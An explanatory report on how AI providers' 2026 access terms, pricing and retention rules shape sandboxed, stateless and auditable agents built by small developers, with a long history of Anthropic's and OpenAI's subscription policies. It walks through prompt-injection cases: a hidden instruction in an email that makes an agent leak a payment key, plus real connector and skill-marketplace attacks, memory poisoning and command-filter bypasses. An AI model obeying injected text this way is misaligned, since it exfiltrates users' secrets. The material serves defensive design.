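# How AI providers' access rules affect the safe agents that small developers can build

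## What makes an AI agent secure, and what does the model's provider control?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. Agents write and run code, manage files and work across several applications. Most people who build agents rent the model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which runs it on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface (API). The company's access conditions therefore affect what those agents may do, what they cost to run and how much of their workings the builder can see. An independent developer, meaning a person or small team without a negotiated enterprise contract, mostly has to accept these conditions.

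Much of an agent's security depends on whether it is designed to be sandboxed, stateless and auditable. A sandboxed agent acts inside an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and secrets it can reach. A stateless agent keeps nothing between runs. An auditable agent has code that other people can inspect and records that let them reconstruct what it saw and did.

### One request, step by step

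Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the program that sends prompts to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 United Nations University report by Liu, defines it as the layer that "mediates between model output and external action". Tools are operations such as reading a mailbox or editing a file. The environment is where those operations take effect. In a careful design, part of it is a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine.

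Take an assistant that two people have built and sell to small businesses. It sorts a user's email and edits the code repository behind the user's website. Its mail tools can read, label and send messages, and its code tools can open a file, change it and run a command. One morning a user asks it to sort the new mail and to fix any bug that a customer has reported. The exchange then follows the loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*:

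1. The harness sends the model the team's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model returns a structured message that names the read-mail tool and gives "unread" as its argument.
3. The harness runs that call against the mail server and receives eleven emails.
4. The harness sends a new request, which contains everything so far plus the text of the eleven emails.
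5. The model returns further calls. The harness applies labels through the mail server and passes file edits and commands to the sandbox.
6. The loop repeats until the model returns an ordinary reply with no tool call in it.

The model does not carry out actions itself. Each of these actions passes through the team's own code, where the team can refuse, isolate or log it, unless the provider runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the team's program receives an answer and a list of what ran. A team that would rather not write the loop can use the Agent SDK, which, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, embeds the loop of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a developer's own program.

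Step four also affects privacy because it sends the user's mail to the provider's servers, and every later call in the same task sends the mail again.

### How one email can leak a secret

Suppose one of the eleven emails is disguised as a bug report. Below the complaint, in type too small for the user to notice, the sender has added an instruction for the assistant to open the project's settings file and email back its contents so that "support" can reproduce the bug. That file contains the key to the user's payment service. The model receives the instruction in step four along with everything else. Its next call opens the file and the one after that sends the email, and the harness allows both because it routinely permits these kinds of call.

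This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a web page, email or file and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the weakness to how models take in text. The team's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The assistant's mail tools provide all three, even without the code tools.

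This pattern has appeared in real products. Willison describes a flaw in GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository, and an agent that read it could fetch material from the user's private repositories and publish it in a pull request. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison also recounts a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, which hid instructions in one-pixel type in a web page disguised as an integration guide. Google's Antigravity coding tool read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through a browser.

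How often such an attack works depends on the model. Willison's warning of a "very good chance" dates from June 2025, and providers have worked on the problem since. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic for them and hires outsiders to attack its systems, but says that even together these safeguards are no guarantee. It adds that there is no rigorous standard test for comparing how well agents resist injections. Willison is just as wary of commercial filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A two-person team can do little about the model's resistance, but it has far more control over what happens after an injection succeeds.

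### What each property limits

A sandbox limits what the hijacked model can reach. In a careless version of the assistant, the harness, the command line and the keys would all share one container. Anthropic's engineers started with that layout when they built Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who got the access tokens stored there could start new, unrestricted sessions. Weaker tokens would have reduced the damage only if an increasingly capable model could do little with them, so the engineers moved the credentials out of reach. For custom tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the outside call, so neither the harness nor the code Claude writes ever holds the credential.

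This kind of proxy is a credential broker. With one in place, the assistant's settings file would contain no usable payment key. A network rule that lets the sandbox connect only to the code host would block most of the other routes out of the sandbox.

None of this covers the send-mail tool, which works on the user's real mailbox. An attacker who injects a request for the last ten messages, rather than the payment key, needs nothing from the container. The team could ask the user to approve every outgoing message. It could also split the work so that one run reads mail but can't send it or touch code, while another edits code but never sees a raw email. Some risk would remain, because the mail run has to pass on a summary of the bug. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) points out that injected content can spread to any agent that uses another agent's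 summaries.

Statelessness limits how long an attack lasts. Deng and colleagues describe memory attacks, in which a single write to an agent's stored notes influences tasks long afterwards. The malicious email might contain only an instruction to note that a supplier's invoices now go to a new address. Nothing leaks until a week later, when the assistant reads the note and forwards an invoice to that address. If the harness discards the container and the notes after each task, it discards the planted instruction too.

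Discarding the notes does not prevent a theft within a single run, and an attack can still carry over to later runs in other ways. The poisoned email is still in the inbox. The repository also acts as memory, because many harnesses load project files as standing guidance, and Liu lists tampering with such files among the main risks of the harness. An assistant that can edit the repository can edit those files, so the team has to lock them or review each change. Discarding the notes also makes the assistant less convenient, since it will not know that this user likes newsletters archived unless the team stores such preferences somewhere the agent can read but not write.

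After the payment key has leaked, the team can use an audit record to find out which file the model opened, which address received the contents and which other users received the same email. They can then replace that one key and warn the right people. Liu calls the ordered sequence of model responses, tool calls and results a trajectory, and he recommends that developers plan its storage from the start. The record can't prevent a leak by itself, but a monitor, meaning a second model or program that checks an agent's actions, can read the same sequence live and hold back the send-mail call. Deng and colleagues cite one system that monitors computer-using agents and can block or roll back their actions.

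The record needs to be stored outside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent cannot rewrite it. It can still be incomplete. In a long task, the harness often replaces old history with a summary, a step called compaction. If the provider does this and returns an opaque block, a reviewer cannot see whether the malicious instruction remained in the text the model worked from. Liu advises recording at least which model and prompt configuration produced the summary.

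An agent that keeps nothing can still have a complete log of a user's mail if the log is stored separately from the agent. In the Managed Agents design, Anthropic keeps an append-only log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, nothing is lost, because its replacement reads the log and continues. For the assistant, the team would let its own reviewers read the log but keep the model from reading it in the next task.

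### Three meanings of "stateless"

Developers and providers use "stateless" to mean three different things. A stateless agent keeps no notes, files or preferences from one task to the next. A stateless programming interface keeps no conversation between calls, so the program must resend the whole exchange each time, as in step four above. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main interface as stateless in this sense. Applied to the provider's storage, the word means that the provider keeps no copy of prompts or responses once it has answered. Anthropic offers this on request as zero data retention (ZDR), with exceptions that include content its safety systems flag, according to its *API and data retention*.

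A design can have any one of these without the others. If the team gives its assistant Anthropic's memory tool, the agent builds up notes for months, but the notes stay on the team's machines and the tool remains eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Conversely, a program can wipe its agent after every task, resend the full history with every call and still leave a copy with the provider. OpenAI stores each object from its Responses API for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, storage is also on by default for new accounts using the older Chat Completions interface.

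Newer features make it even harder to infer what a provider stores from what an agent remembers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the beta launch of message threads to 2 November 2026. With a thread, Anthropic's servers hold the conversation and the program sends only what is new, so the interface is no longer stateless. The contents stay in encrypted memory, never reach durable storage and disappear within an hour of the last use, but Anthropic still counts threads as ineligible for ZDR. With Managed Agents, by contrast, a developer can run an agent without memory by opening a new session for every task, but Anthropic keeps each session's transcript until the developer deletes it.

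A stateful interface also does not necessarily save money. Even when a program refers to an earlier response instead of resending it, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain again.

Only a stateless agent helps against the delayed invoice fraud. Zero retention guards against someone obtaining the user's mail from the provider's stored copies.

### Access routes and levers

Developers access a rented model in one of three ways. With a subscription login, a person pays a flat fee and signs in, and the software then uses the OAuth token issued at sign-in. An API key is a secret that lets a program call the model directly, and the provider bills for each token of text. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock, offers the model through a customer's existing cloud account and bills that account. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists all three as ways to access Claude Code.

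Developers have fewer options when they build a product for other people. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms, subscription login is for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications, and product developers should use an API key or a cloud provider. The two-person team would therefore hold its own API key and pay for every token used to process its users' mail.

The team writes the harness, configures the sandbox and keeps the log. The provider holds these levers:

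| Lever | What the provider decides | Example from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Who may use which route, and for what | Anthropic bars developers from routing requests through their users' subscription plans |
| Price | The charge per token, and discounts for reusing text the model has already processed | Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and twice that for Claude Fable 5.2 |
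| Rate limits | How much an account may send in a given time | Anthropic sets default limits for usage tiers called Start, Build and Scale |
| Retention | What the provider stores, and for how long | Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its "Covered Models", which include Fable 5.2, unless it authorises otherwise |
| Visibility | How much of the model's working the developer receives | Anthropic leaves the thinking text from Opus 5.5 empty unless the request asks for a summary |
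| Enforcement | When to restrict or ban an account | Anthropic may enforce its login rules without prior notice |

If one customer misuses the assistant, a ban on the team's account would stop the service for all the others. Since October 2026, developers have been able to register their end customers with Anthropic through what the release notes call "user profiles", and a safety action can then apply to one customer alone.

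Which of these controls a reseller takes over depends on who runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs the servers that answer requests, manages the rate limits and processes the data. *Claude Platform on AWS* describes another AWS service, in which AWS handles only sign-in, access control and billing, while Anthropic runs everything else, including rate limits and data processing. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock customers choose a retention setting for each region, and that one setting stores nothing. For certain models, however, AWS requires a setting that lets it keep the data and share it with the company that made the model.

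## Which harnesses may use a paid subscription, and why did the rules keep changing?

The two-person team in the email example pays for every token because Anthropic bars it from running the assistant on its customers' Claude subscriptions. Many developers would prefer to use those subscriptions because a flat fee buys far more work than the same money spent through an API key. VentureBeat quotes a Hacker News user who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the Max plan cost $200. Anthropic changed its rules on outside harnesses several times in 2026. The current rules depend on who wrote the harness, who signs in and whose work the agent is doing.

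### From the January block to the October credits

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, worked with Claude subscriptions by sending headers that made its requests look as if they came from Claude Code, so Anthropic's servers applied the flat-fee plan. In January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting these requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". The new filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and Anthropic reversed those bans. Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw also stopped working, according to *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

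The OpenCode team responded immediately with a $200-a-month tier that, VentureBeat reports, sends traffic through an enterprise API gateway instead of consumer logins. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also said he was working with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their subscriptions inside OpenCode.

Anthropic changed its documentation in February to state that using login tokens from Free, Pro or Max accounts "in any other product, tool, or service" violated its terms. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes the alarm that followed. NanoClaw, a small agent built on the Agent SDK, used this kind of login when setting up new users, and one developer on Reddit said he wanted the last two months of his life back. Shihipar then explained that personal use and local experiments were fine, but that people building a business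 on the Agent SDK should use an API key. Anthropic said that "nothing changes" in how customers had been using their accounts and that it would not cancel any accounts.

About seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that from 4 April subscription limits would no longer cover third-party harnesses, according to an email that a subscriber, firloop, posted in *Tell HN*. Enforcement began with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can work around the clock, and Anthropic said it would extend to the others shortly. Unlike the January block, the April rule let subscribers keep using these tools with a Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go charge on top of the plan. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, and refunds for anyone who wanted to leave.

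In May the company announced another arrangement, under which subscribers would get a monthly credit to spend on agents, including third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw. The company would count this spending separately from the ordinary plan limits. The credit would cover the Agent SDK, Claude Code's integration with GitHub Actions, outside apps that authenticate through the SDK, and `claude -p`, a mode of Claude Code useful in scripts because it carries out one instruction, prints the result and exits.

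This nominally brought OpenClaw back into the plans, but subscribers who already ran scripts under their ordinary limits would have had to move that work to the new meter. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that critical replies, some accusing the company of gaslighting, filled the thread under the product manager's announcement.

The plan was due to start on 15 June. 字母榜 reports that Anthropic suspended it about two hours after announcing that it had taken effect. Since then, Anthropic's help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* has stated that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

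That sentence seems to conflict with what users of other harnesses saw. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning from Pi, an open-source coding agent with built-in support for Claude login, that Anthropic would bill third-party harness use per token as extra usage, outside the plan limits. The two notices most likely concern different software. The suspended plan dealt with outside apps that run on the Agent SDK, and therefore on Anthropic's own loop. Pi uses the Claude login but runs its own loop, so the April rule still applied to it. Anthropic's help page does not make this distinction, and a subscriber could easily take "third-party app" to include Pi.

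On 7 October Anthropic began giving Max, Ultra and Team subscribers a new kind of monthly credit, which they can spend only through an API key. The subscription limits did not change.

### What Anthropic's rules allow now

Anthropic's legal page for Claude Code, as it stood in November 2026, is stricter and more detailed than the February wording. The basic division is still subscription login for Anthropic's own applications and API keys or cloud accounts for products. The page fills it in as follows:

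- Anthropic's advertised limits for Pro, Max and Ultra assume "ordinary, individual usage", whether a subscriber works in Claude Code or through the Agent SDK.
- The rule for products applies even to those built with the Agent SDK.
- The ban on routing requests through customers' subscriptions covers the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and developers may not offer Claude.ai login in their own applications either.
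- They also may not collect, store or pass along Claude.ai credentials or session tokens. Users have to complete the sign-in on Anthropic's own screens.
- A business may preinstall or run Claude Code in its product, for instance in a hosted sandbox, if it accepts the Commercial Terms, leaves the program unmodified and keeps every built-in way of signing in. Each end user must then sign in with their own plan, API key or cloud credential and pay for their own usage. The business may not pay on their behalf or resell access.
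- A customer may put its own API key in a development environment, a secrets manager or a machine image for its own authorised users, provided that the bill goes to the owner of the key and nobody resells the usage.

Anthropic tells Agent SDK developers on its legal page to use API keys, but tells subscribers on its help page that the Agent SDK draws on their plan. Both statements hold because the legal page covers what developers may offer to others, while the help page covers how Anthropic meters subscribers' own use.

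Suppose a subscriber writes a script that calls `claude -p` every morning to sort the new bug reports in her own project. She signed in through Anthropic's login screens and is running Claude Code for her own work, so the script breaks no rule as long as it counts as ordinary individual use. Anthropic gives no number for how much use is ordinary. The script's usage counts toward her plan limits.

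If the two-person team put the same script on a server and sold the service to small businesses, it would need an API key, even without changing the code, because it would be using Claude to serve other people. It would still need one if it asked each customer to connect a Max plan to the assistant. Although the customers have paid for those plans, the team would be routing requests through their credentials.

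The opposite payment rule applies to hosted copies of Claude Code. If a company rents out cloud sandboxes with Claude Code already installed, its customers may sign in with their own subscriptions, and the company may not pay for their usage. This is the one clearly permitted way for customers to use their Claude plans in a developer's product. But the developer must supply Claude Code exactly as Anthropic publishes it and cannot substitute its own agent loop, even a carefully built one.

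Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about tools like Pi, which send the subscription token themselves from a harness that Anthropic did not write. In its April email, Anthropic told subscribers that they could keep using such tools with their Claude login if they paid for extra usage, but its legal page forbids developers to offer that login. Developers of these tools therefore risk enforcement, which Anthropic may carry out without notice. Subscribers gain little because, as Invidious Musings complains, a plan saves no money when they pay per token anyway.

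| How the agent runs | Who signs in | What pays | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subscriber's own script, on `claude -p` or the Agent SDK | The subscriber | Her plan limits | Allowed for ordinary individual use |
| A product built on the Agent SDK | The developer, with an API key or cloud account | The developer's account | Allowed; the developer may not offer Claude login |
| Unmodified Claude Code in a hosted product | Each end user, through Anthropic's screens | The end user's plan, key or cloud account | Allowed on conditions; the host may not pay or resell |
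| Another harness that sends the subscription token | The subscriber, through the tool | Extra usage, per token | Developers may not offer it |
| Another harness with the user's own API key | The user | The API balance, including any October credits | Allowed |

One common case doesn't clearly fit any row of the table. A hobbyist publishes a free agent built on the Agent SDK, and other people run it on their own computers, where they are already signed in to Claude Code. The hobbyist never handles their login tokens and earns nothing. Under the June notice, this usage draws on each person's plan, and Shihipar's February explanation allows local experiments. But the legal page refers to "products or services" without exempting free ones. Engineer's Codex called the boundary between experiment and product fuzzy in February, and the later clauses on hosting and credentials don't clarify it for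 this hobbyist, who can avoid the doubt by having the tool ask for an API key.

The ban on storing tokens also has a security benefit, although Anthropic does not give this as its reason. An attacker who breaks into a service that stores its customers' session tokens gets access to all their Claude accounts. If the service uses an API key kept in a credential broker instead, the loss is limited to the developer's own account, and the developer can replace the key.

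### What the October credits changed

The terms of the October credits do not support the conclusion, drawn in some reports, that Anthropic had lifted its ban on outside harnesses. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, a subscriber has to link the plan to an organisation in the Claude Console, where developers manage API keys, and the credits go into that organisation's balance. A third-party harness can spend them only if its user gives it an API key from that organisation. The credits do not change whether a user can sign in to the harness with a Claude subscription.

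Another Chinese report, 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), got this right. It announced that Anthropic had connected subscriptions with the API, but explained that outside tools can use the money if they accept a Claude API key, and that interactive Claude Code cannot use it.

Max 5x subscribers receive $100 a month and Max 20x subscribers receive $200. Team plans receive $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, in a shared pool of at most $500. Free, Pro and Enterprise customers get nothing, and new subscribers have to wait seven days. Customers can spend the money on any available Claude model through the Messages API, batch processing, Managed Agents or the Agent SDK, but not on Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

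Unspent credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. Everyone with an API key in the linked organisation draws on the same balance, so one runaway agent can use up a whole team's credits. If the balance reaches zero and the organisation has bought no credits of its own, requests stop until the next month. The subscriber has to ask support to move the link to another organisation.

Anthropic describes the credits as a way to build Claude into one's own apps and agents. That makes them the first allowance included with a Claude plan that developers can use in any harness without disguising the harness or paying for extra usage. The credits fund API-key access, which Anthropic had been recommending since February. They may be enough for a person testing an isolated harness at home, but a product with paying customers will also need a paid balance.

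### Google: suspensions reported by customers

The evidence about Google comes from customers describing what happened to their accounts, not from Google's terms. A subscriber to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* on Google's developer forum to complain about a wave of suspensions among paying users who had connected the OpenClaw agent. The subscriber says that Google gave no warning and answered appeals with automated replies, and that its terms didn't explicitly rule out such tools. The subscriber points out that Google already had rate limits, five-hour windows and weekly caps, and asks it to slow heavy users down instead of locking them out.

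Another user replied that he had lost access for using OpenCode and had never tried OpenClaw. He suspected that Anthropic was enforcing its own terms through Google, because Antigravity also offers Claude models, but he gave no evidence. Puter, a company that sells developer tools, mentions a similar restriction on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

These reports show that some people lost access, but not how many, under which clause, or whether Google later restored it. If a developer has customers connect a Google subscription to an outside agent, Google may suspend the customers' accounts, and they may lose the login they use for their main work.

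### OpenAI: staff approval first, written permission later

OpenAI took the opposite course, and for months its employees were more permissive than its written terms. In April, Puter described how an outside app could use a person's ChatGPT subscription by sending requests through a program on their computer that imitated Codex. Anthropic had blocked much the same technique in January. The method worked and OpenClaw used it, but OpenAI did not officially support it.

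OpenAI's support became more open in May, when the code editor company Zed (2026) announced that it had worked with OpenAI to let users sign in to the editor's own agent with a ChatGPT account and get the same usage as in Codex. Zed contrasted this with Anthropic's plan for separate credits and with GitHub Copilot's move to usage-based billing on 1 June.

Yet a late-May copy of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* still forbade customers from using ChatGPT to power third-party services. OpenAI's January 2026 Terms of Use, as quoted on a developer blog (ice-ice-bear, 2026), also barred users from extracting data programmatically and from selling or leasing the services. Given these terms, a cautious lawyer could have advised a small company against doing what OpenAI was helping Zed to do.

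Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said that Pi and OpenCode each accounted for about 5% of Codex's production traffic and that people could use their ChatGPT accounts in many other tools too, according to Manifest's *ChatGPT Plus*. Manifest, itself a vendor, estimates that the $20 plan bought $100 to $200 worth of tokens. It found that the terms neither allowed nor prohibited using the plan in other tools, and warned readers that the offer might not last.

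OpenAI did limit resale. *OpenAI Clarifies Codex Limits*, an August summary by the aggregator Daily News, reports that OpenAI had restricted accounts whose owners used tools such as Sub2API to turn subscriptions into API traffic. Sub2API pools several subscriptions and gives its own API keys to anyone who wants them. Sottiaux said that this use had triggered the company's anti-fraud controls, and that people who signed in to Pi or OpenCode with their own accounts were not at risk.

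OpenAI gave formal permission at its developer conference on 29 September. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes an expanded commitment to "an open ecosystem". On the same day, Shipper (2026) reported in *Vibe Check* that Plus and Pro subscribers could use their plans in other apps, starting with about 15 partners.

The written rule now requires two separate approvals. A user first signs in to the partner's tool with a ChatGPT account, which shares the user's name, email address and profile picture with the tool. The tool can then request permission to use the allowance in the user's plan. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* says this second approval does not permit sharing credentials or reselling access. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, users can cap how much of their allowance a tool uses, and the tool cannot see their conversations or memory. A hijacked tool could therefore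 waste the allowance up to any cap the user has set, but could not use this permission to read the user's chat history.

Sharing is off until the user turns it on. It can include credits the user has bought, although OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* forbids transferring or reselling them. OpenAI's current page on the Pro plan still bans shared credentials, resale and automatic data extraction.

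An independent developer does not get this permission automatically. OpenAI launched the scheme with a limited set of partners and asks other developers to apply through a form. If OpenAI accepted the two-person team, each customer could run the email assistant on their own ChatGPT plan. Anthropic's rules do not allow the team's own harness to use customers' Claude plans in this way. Until OpenAI accepts it, the team can use an API key, or it can do as Pi and OpenCode do and rely on Sottiaux's assurance.

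Staff statements have proved a weak basis for a business. Anthropic's February assurance was narrowly true, in that the company did not announce mass cancellations, but by early April anyone who had built on OpenClaw and a Max plan was paying per token. OpenAI has done nothing comparable to Pi and OpenCode users. Their permission still depends on an executive's posts, though, while partners have a published rule and a consent screen. A developer outside the partner programme has no document to cite if OpenAI's anti-fraud filter flags his users.

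### Load, faults and flat fees

Anthropic's main reason for the April cut-off was capacity. The email said that third-party harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems". According to Axios, a person may write dozens to hundreds of prompts a day, whereas a coding agent working alone can make thousands of requests, rerun tests without pause and call other models. 字母榜 cites an unattributed estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. Axios adds that Anthropic has struggled to get enough computing power, partly because it is the top choice among the coders who use agents most.

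Critics on Hacker News replied that the plans already limited usage over five hours and over a week, whichever program sent the requests. Users estimated that reaching the five-hour limit used 10% to 20% of the weekly allowance. At that rate, an agent running continuously at full use would exhaust the allowance after 25 to 50 of the week's 168 hours. One commenter suggested that if continuous use was the problem, Anthropic could count it more heavily against the limit for both people and programs.

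The defenders' best answer is that a provider sets a flat fee on the assumption that most customers will leave much of their allowance unused. An easily installed agent makes heavy automated use possible for thousands of people who would never have written a script. One commenter guessed that a typical subscriber used about 15% of the theoretical maximum and an OpenClaw user six to eight times as much as a human. Anthropic has published no figures of its own, but the reasoning applies to any flat-rate service.

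Limited capacity explains why Anthropic would want to charge heavy users more, but it does not fully explain why the charge depends on who wrote the harness. Claude Code has its own command for repeating a task, `/loop`, which one critic said he regularly used to exhaust the largest plan. Since the June pause, subscribers' `claude -p` scripts have also counted against the ordinary limits. Anthropic therefore allows automated use under a flat fee when it runs through Anthropic's own program. The May plan would have moved SDK scripts and outside agents to the same separate meter, treating them more alike, but subscribers' anger may have helped to stop it.

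Shihipar gave a different reason in January, saying that harnesses posing as Claude Code produced bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not properly diagnose, and that users blamed the model when something broke. This is a good argument against disguise, because when another program labels its requests as Claude Code's, Anthropic's engineers lack reliable information about the software that produced a fault. The argument also fits the rule that companies hosting Claude Code must leave it unmodified.

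This argument is weaker when applied to outside harnesses in general. OpenCode can produce the same odd behaviour with an API key, which Anthropic allows, as with a subscription token. A harness could also identify itself honestly, which would let Anthropic separate its errors from Claude Code's. OpenAI serves about a tenth of Codex traffic through Pi and OpenCode, which suggests that a provider can handle outside harnesses, though Sottiaux's figures don't show how many faults those users report or what it costs to support them.

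### The lock-in objection

Many critics believe that Anthropic wants to keep people inside its own products. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". A commenter under firloop's post argued that Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to retain customers and that OpenClaw gave it a good cover story. Invidious Musings complains about the effect on quality. Its author prefers OpenCode's interface but cannot use his subscription there, and he thinks Anthropic can let Claude Code fall behind because subscribers cannot use their plans elsewhere.

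Anthropic's April email gives this some support. The company wrote that it had to "prioritize our customers using our core products", which states a preference for its own tools, even if only to ration scarce capacity. The price gap also favors those tools. A subscriber who moves from Claude Code to an outside harness pays per token for work the plan would have covered, even if the new harness uses fewer tokens.

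Some of Anthropic's policies, though, suggest that it isn't trying to seal off its customers. It sells API access to people who use rival harnesses, and since October it has given its larger subscribers money to spend on that access. It also requires companies that host Claude Code to keep the option of signing in through another cloud provider. Some users thought the January block was mild, and one developer noted that Anthropic could have charged the offenders API prices retroactively.

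OpenAI's openness also has commercial motives. When Anthropic announced its May plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Peter Steinberger, the founder of OpenClaw, had joined OpenAI by February. A company trying to win coders from the market leader has good reason to subsidise whatever harness they like, but less reason once they have switched. Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually because they all face the same costs.

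The evidence fits a mixed explanation, in which Anthropic had to restrict something because it was short of computing power and had priced its flat-fee plans for human use, and it chose restrictions that left its own harness with the price advantage. Whatever the motive, an independent developer's safer harness has to compete with Claude Code at API prices, unless its users' October credits cover the bill.

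Developers who use an API key still depend on the provider. Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product. VentureBeat links this clause to the loss of Claude access at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose staff had been using the models through the Cursor code editor. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of the direct capacity that Windsurf, another coding tool, used for Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf withdrew direct access from free users, asked people to bring their own API keys and promoted Google's Gemini as a stable alternative. It took weeks to restore direct access for paying customers.

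## Do the rules favour harnesses that are isolated and open to inspection?

OpenClaw and NanoClaw are free, open-source assistants that people run on their own computers and talk to through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. By default, OpenClaw gives the agent free access to its owner's computer, while NanoClaw confines the agent because its maintainers expect an attacker to take it over sooner or later. If providers rewarded isolation or readable code, NanoClaw's users ought to get better terms than OpenClaw's. Anthropic does give them better terms, but not because NanoClaw isolates its agent.

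### OpenClaw's defaults and its security record

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot and settled on its present name the following January. Its central program, the Gateway, holds the messaging connections, settings and credentials and routes the model's tool calls. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the Gateway's own machine without an approval prompt. The project considers this suitable for an assistant that serves one trusted person, and its security guidance describes the default as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

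If the user in the email example ran her assistant on OpenClaw with these settings, the instruction hidden in the fake bug report could direct the model to any file her account can open, not just the project's settings file. That includes files containing keys for unrelated services.

Other defaults are more cautious. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on an ordinary installation the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code, and group chats need an allowlist. These settings control who can talk to the agent, but they offer little protection against a hostile email that arrives in a mailbox the agent is supposed to read.

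OpenClaw's sandbox is strict when the owner turns it on. The standard Docker profile has no network connection, a read-only system and no administrator rights, and OpenClaw rejects any call that would escape to the host while the sandbox is active. The project has also added "cloud workers", disposable machines that do a session's coding work without holding any lasting credential for the model, GitHub or a cloud account.

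In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 121 concerned the Gateway's connection layer, and seven of those were critical. Another 119 concerned the messaging adapters, which often recognised a permitted sender by details that the sender could change. A further 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. It judged commands by their text, so attackers could get past it by breaking a line in an unexpected place or abbreviating an option. The container boundary accounted for 39. The researchers criticised OpenClaw for never enforcing isolation itself, which left the strength of the sandbox entirely dependent on the container's settings.

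OpenClaw's own figures are larger. Steinberger writes that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports amounted to "the agent runs commands", which it is designed to do. His complaint about careless reports is fair, but the project judges each report against a trust model that treats unprompted commands on the host as expected behaviour, so a report it closes as invalid can still describe something that would alarm the machine's owner.

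Careless installation also left many copies of OpenClaw open to the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 on 31 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 in February, 12,812 of them open to remote takeover. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports more than 135,000 by 12 February. The Gateway listens only locally by default, except in OpenClaw's container images, which listen on an exposed address, so many of these owners had presumably changed a setting.

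Owners can also download add-on instructions, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) raised its count of malicious skills from 341 to 824 by 16 February, while the marketplace grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700. According to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, these skills were so dangerous because they had the same authority as the agent, so whoever wrote one could act through the owner's signed-in accounts. MITRE (2026) describes a demonstration in which a researcher's poisoned skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

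The record since then is better. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, two high-severity and none critical. The project fixed all that needed action. New flaws still turn up, as expected in a program of this size. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity failure to check authorisation in OpenClaw's Slack connection.

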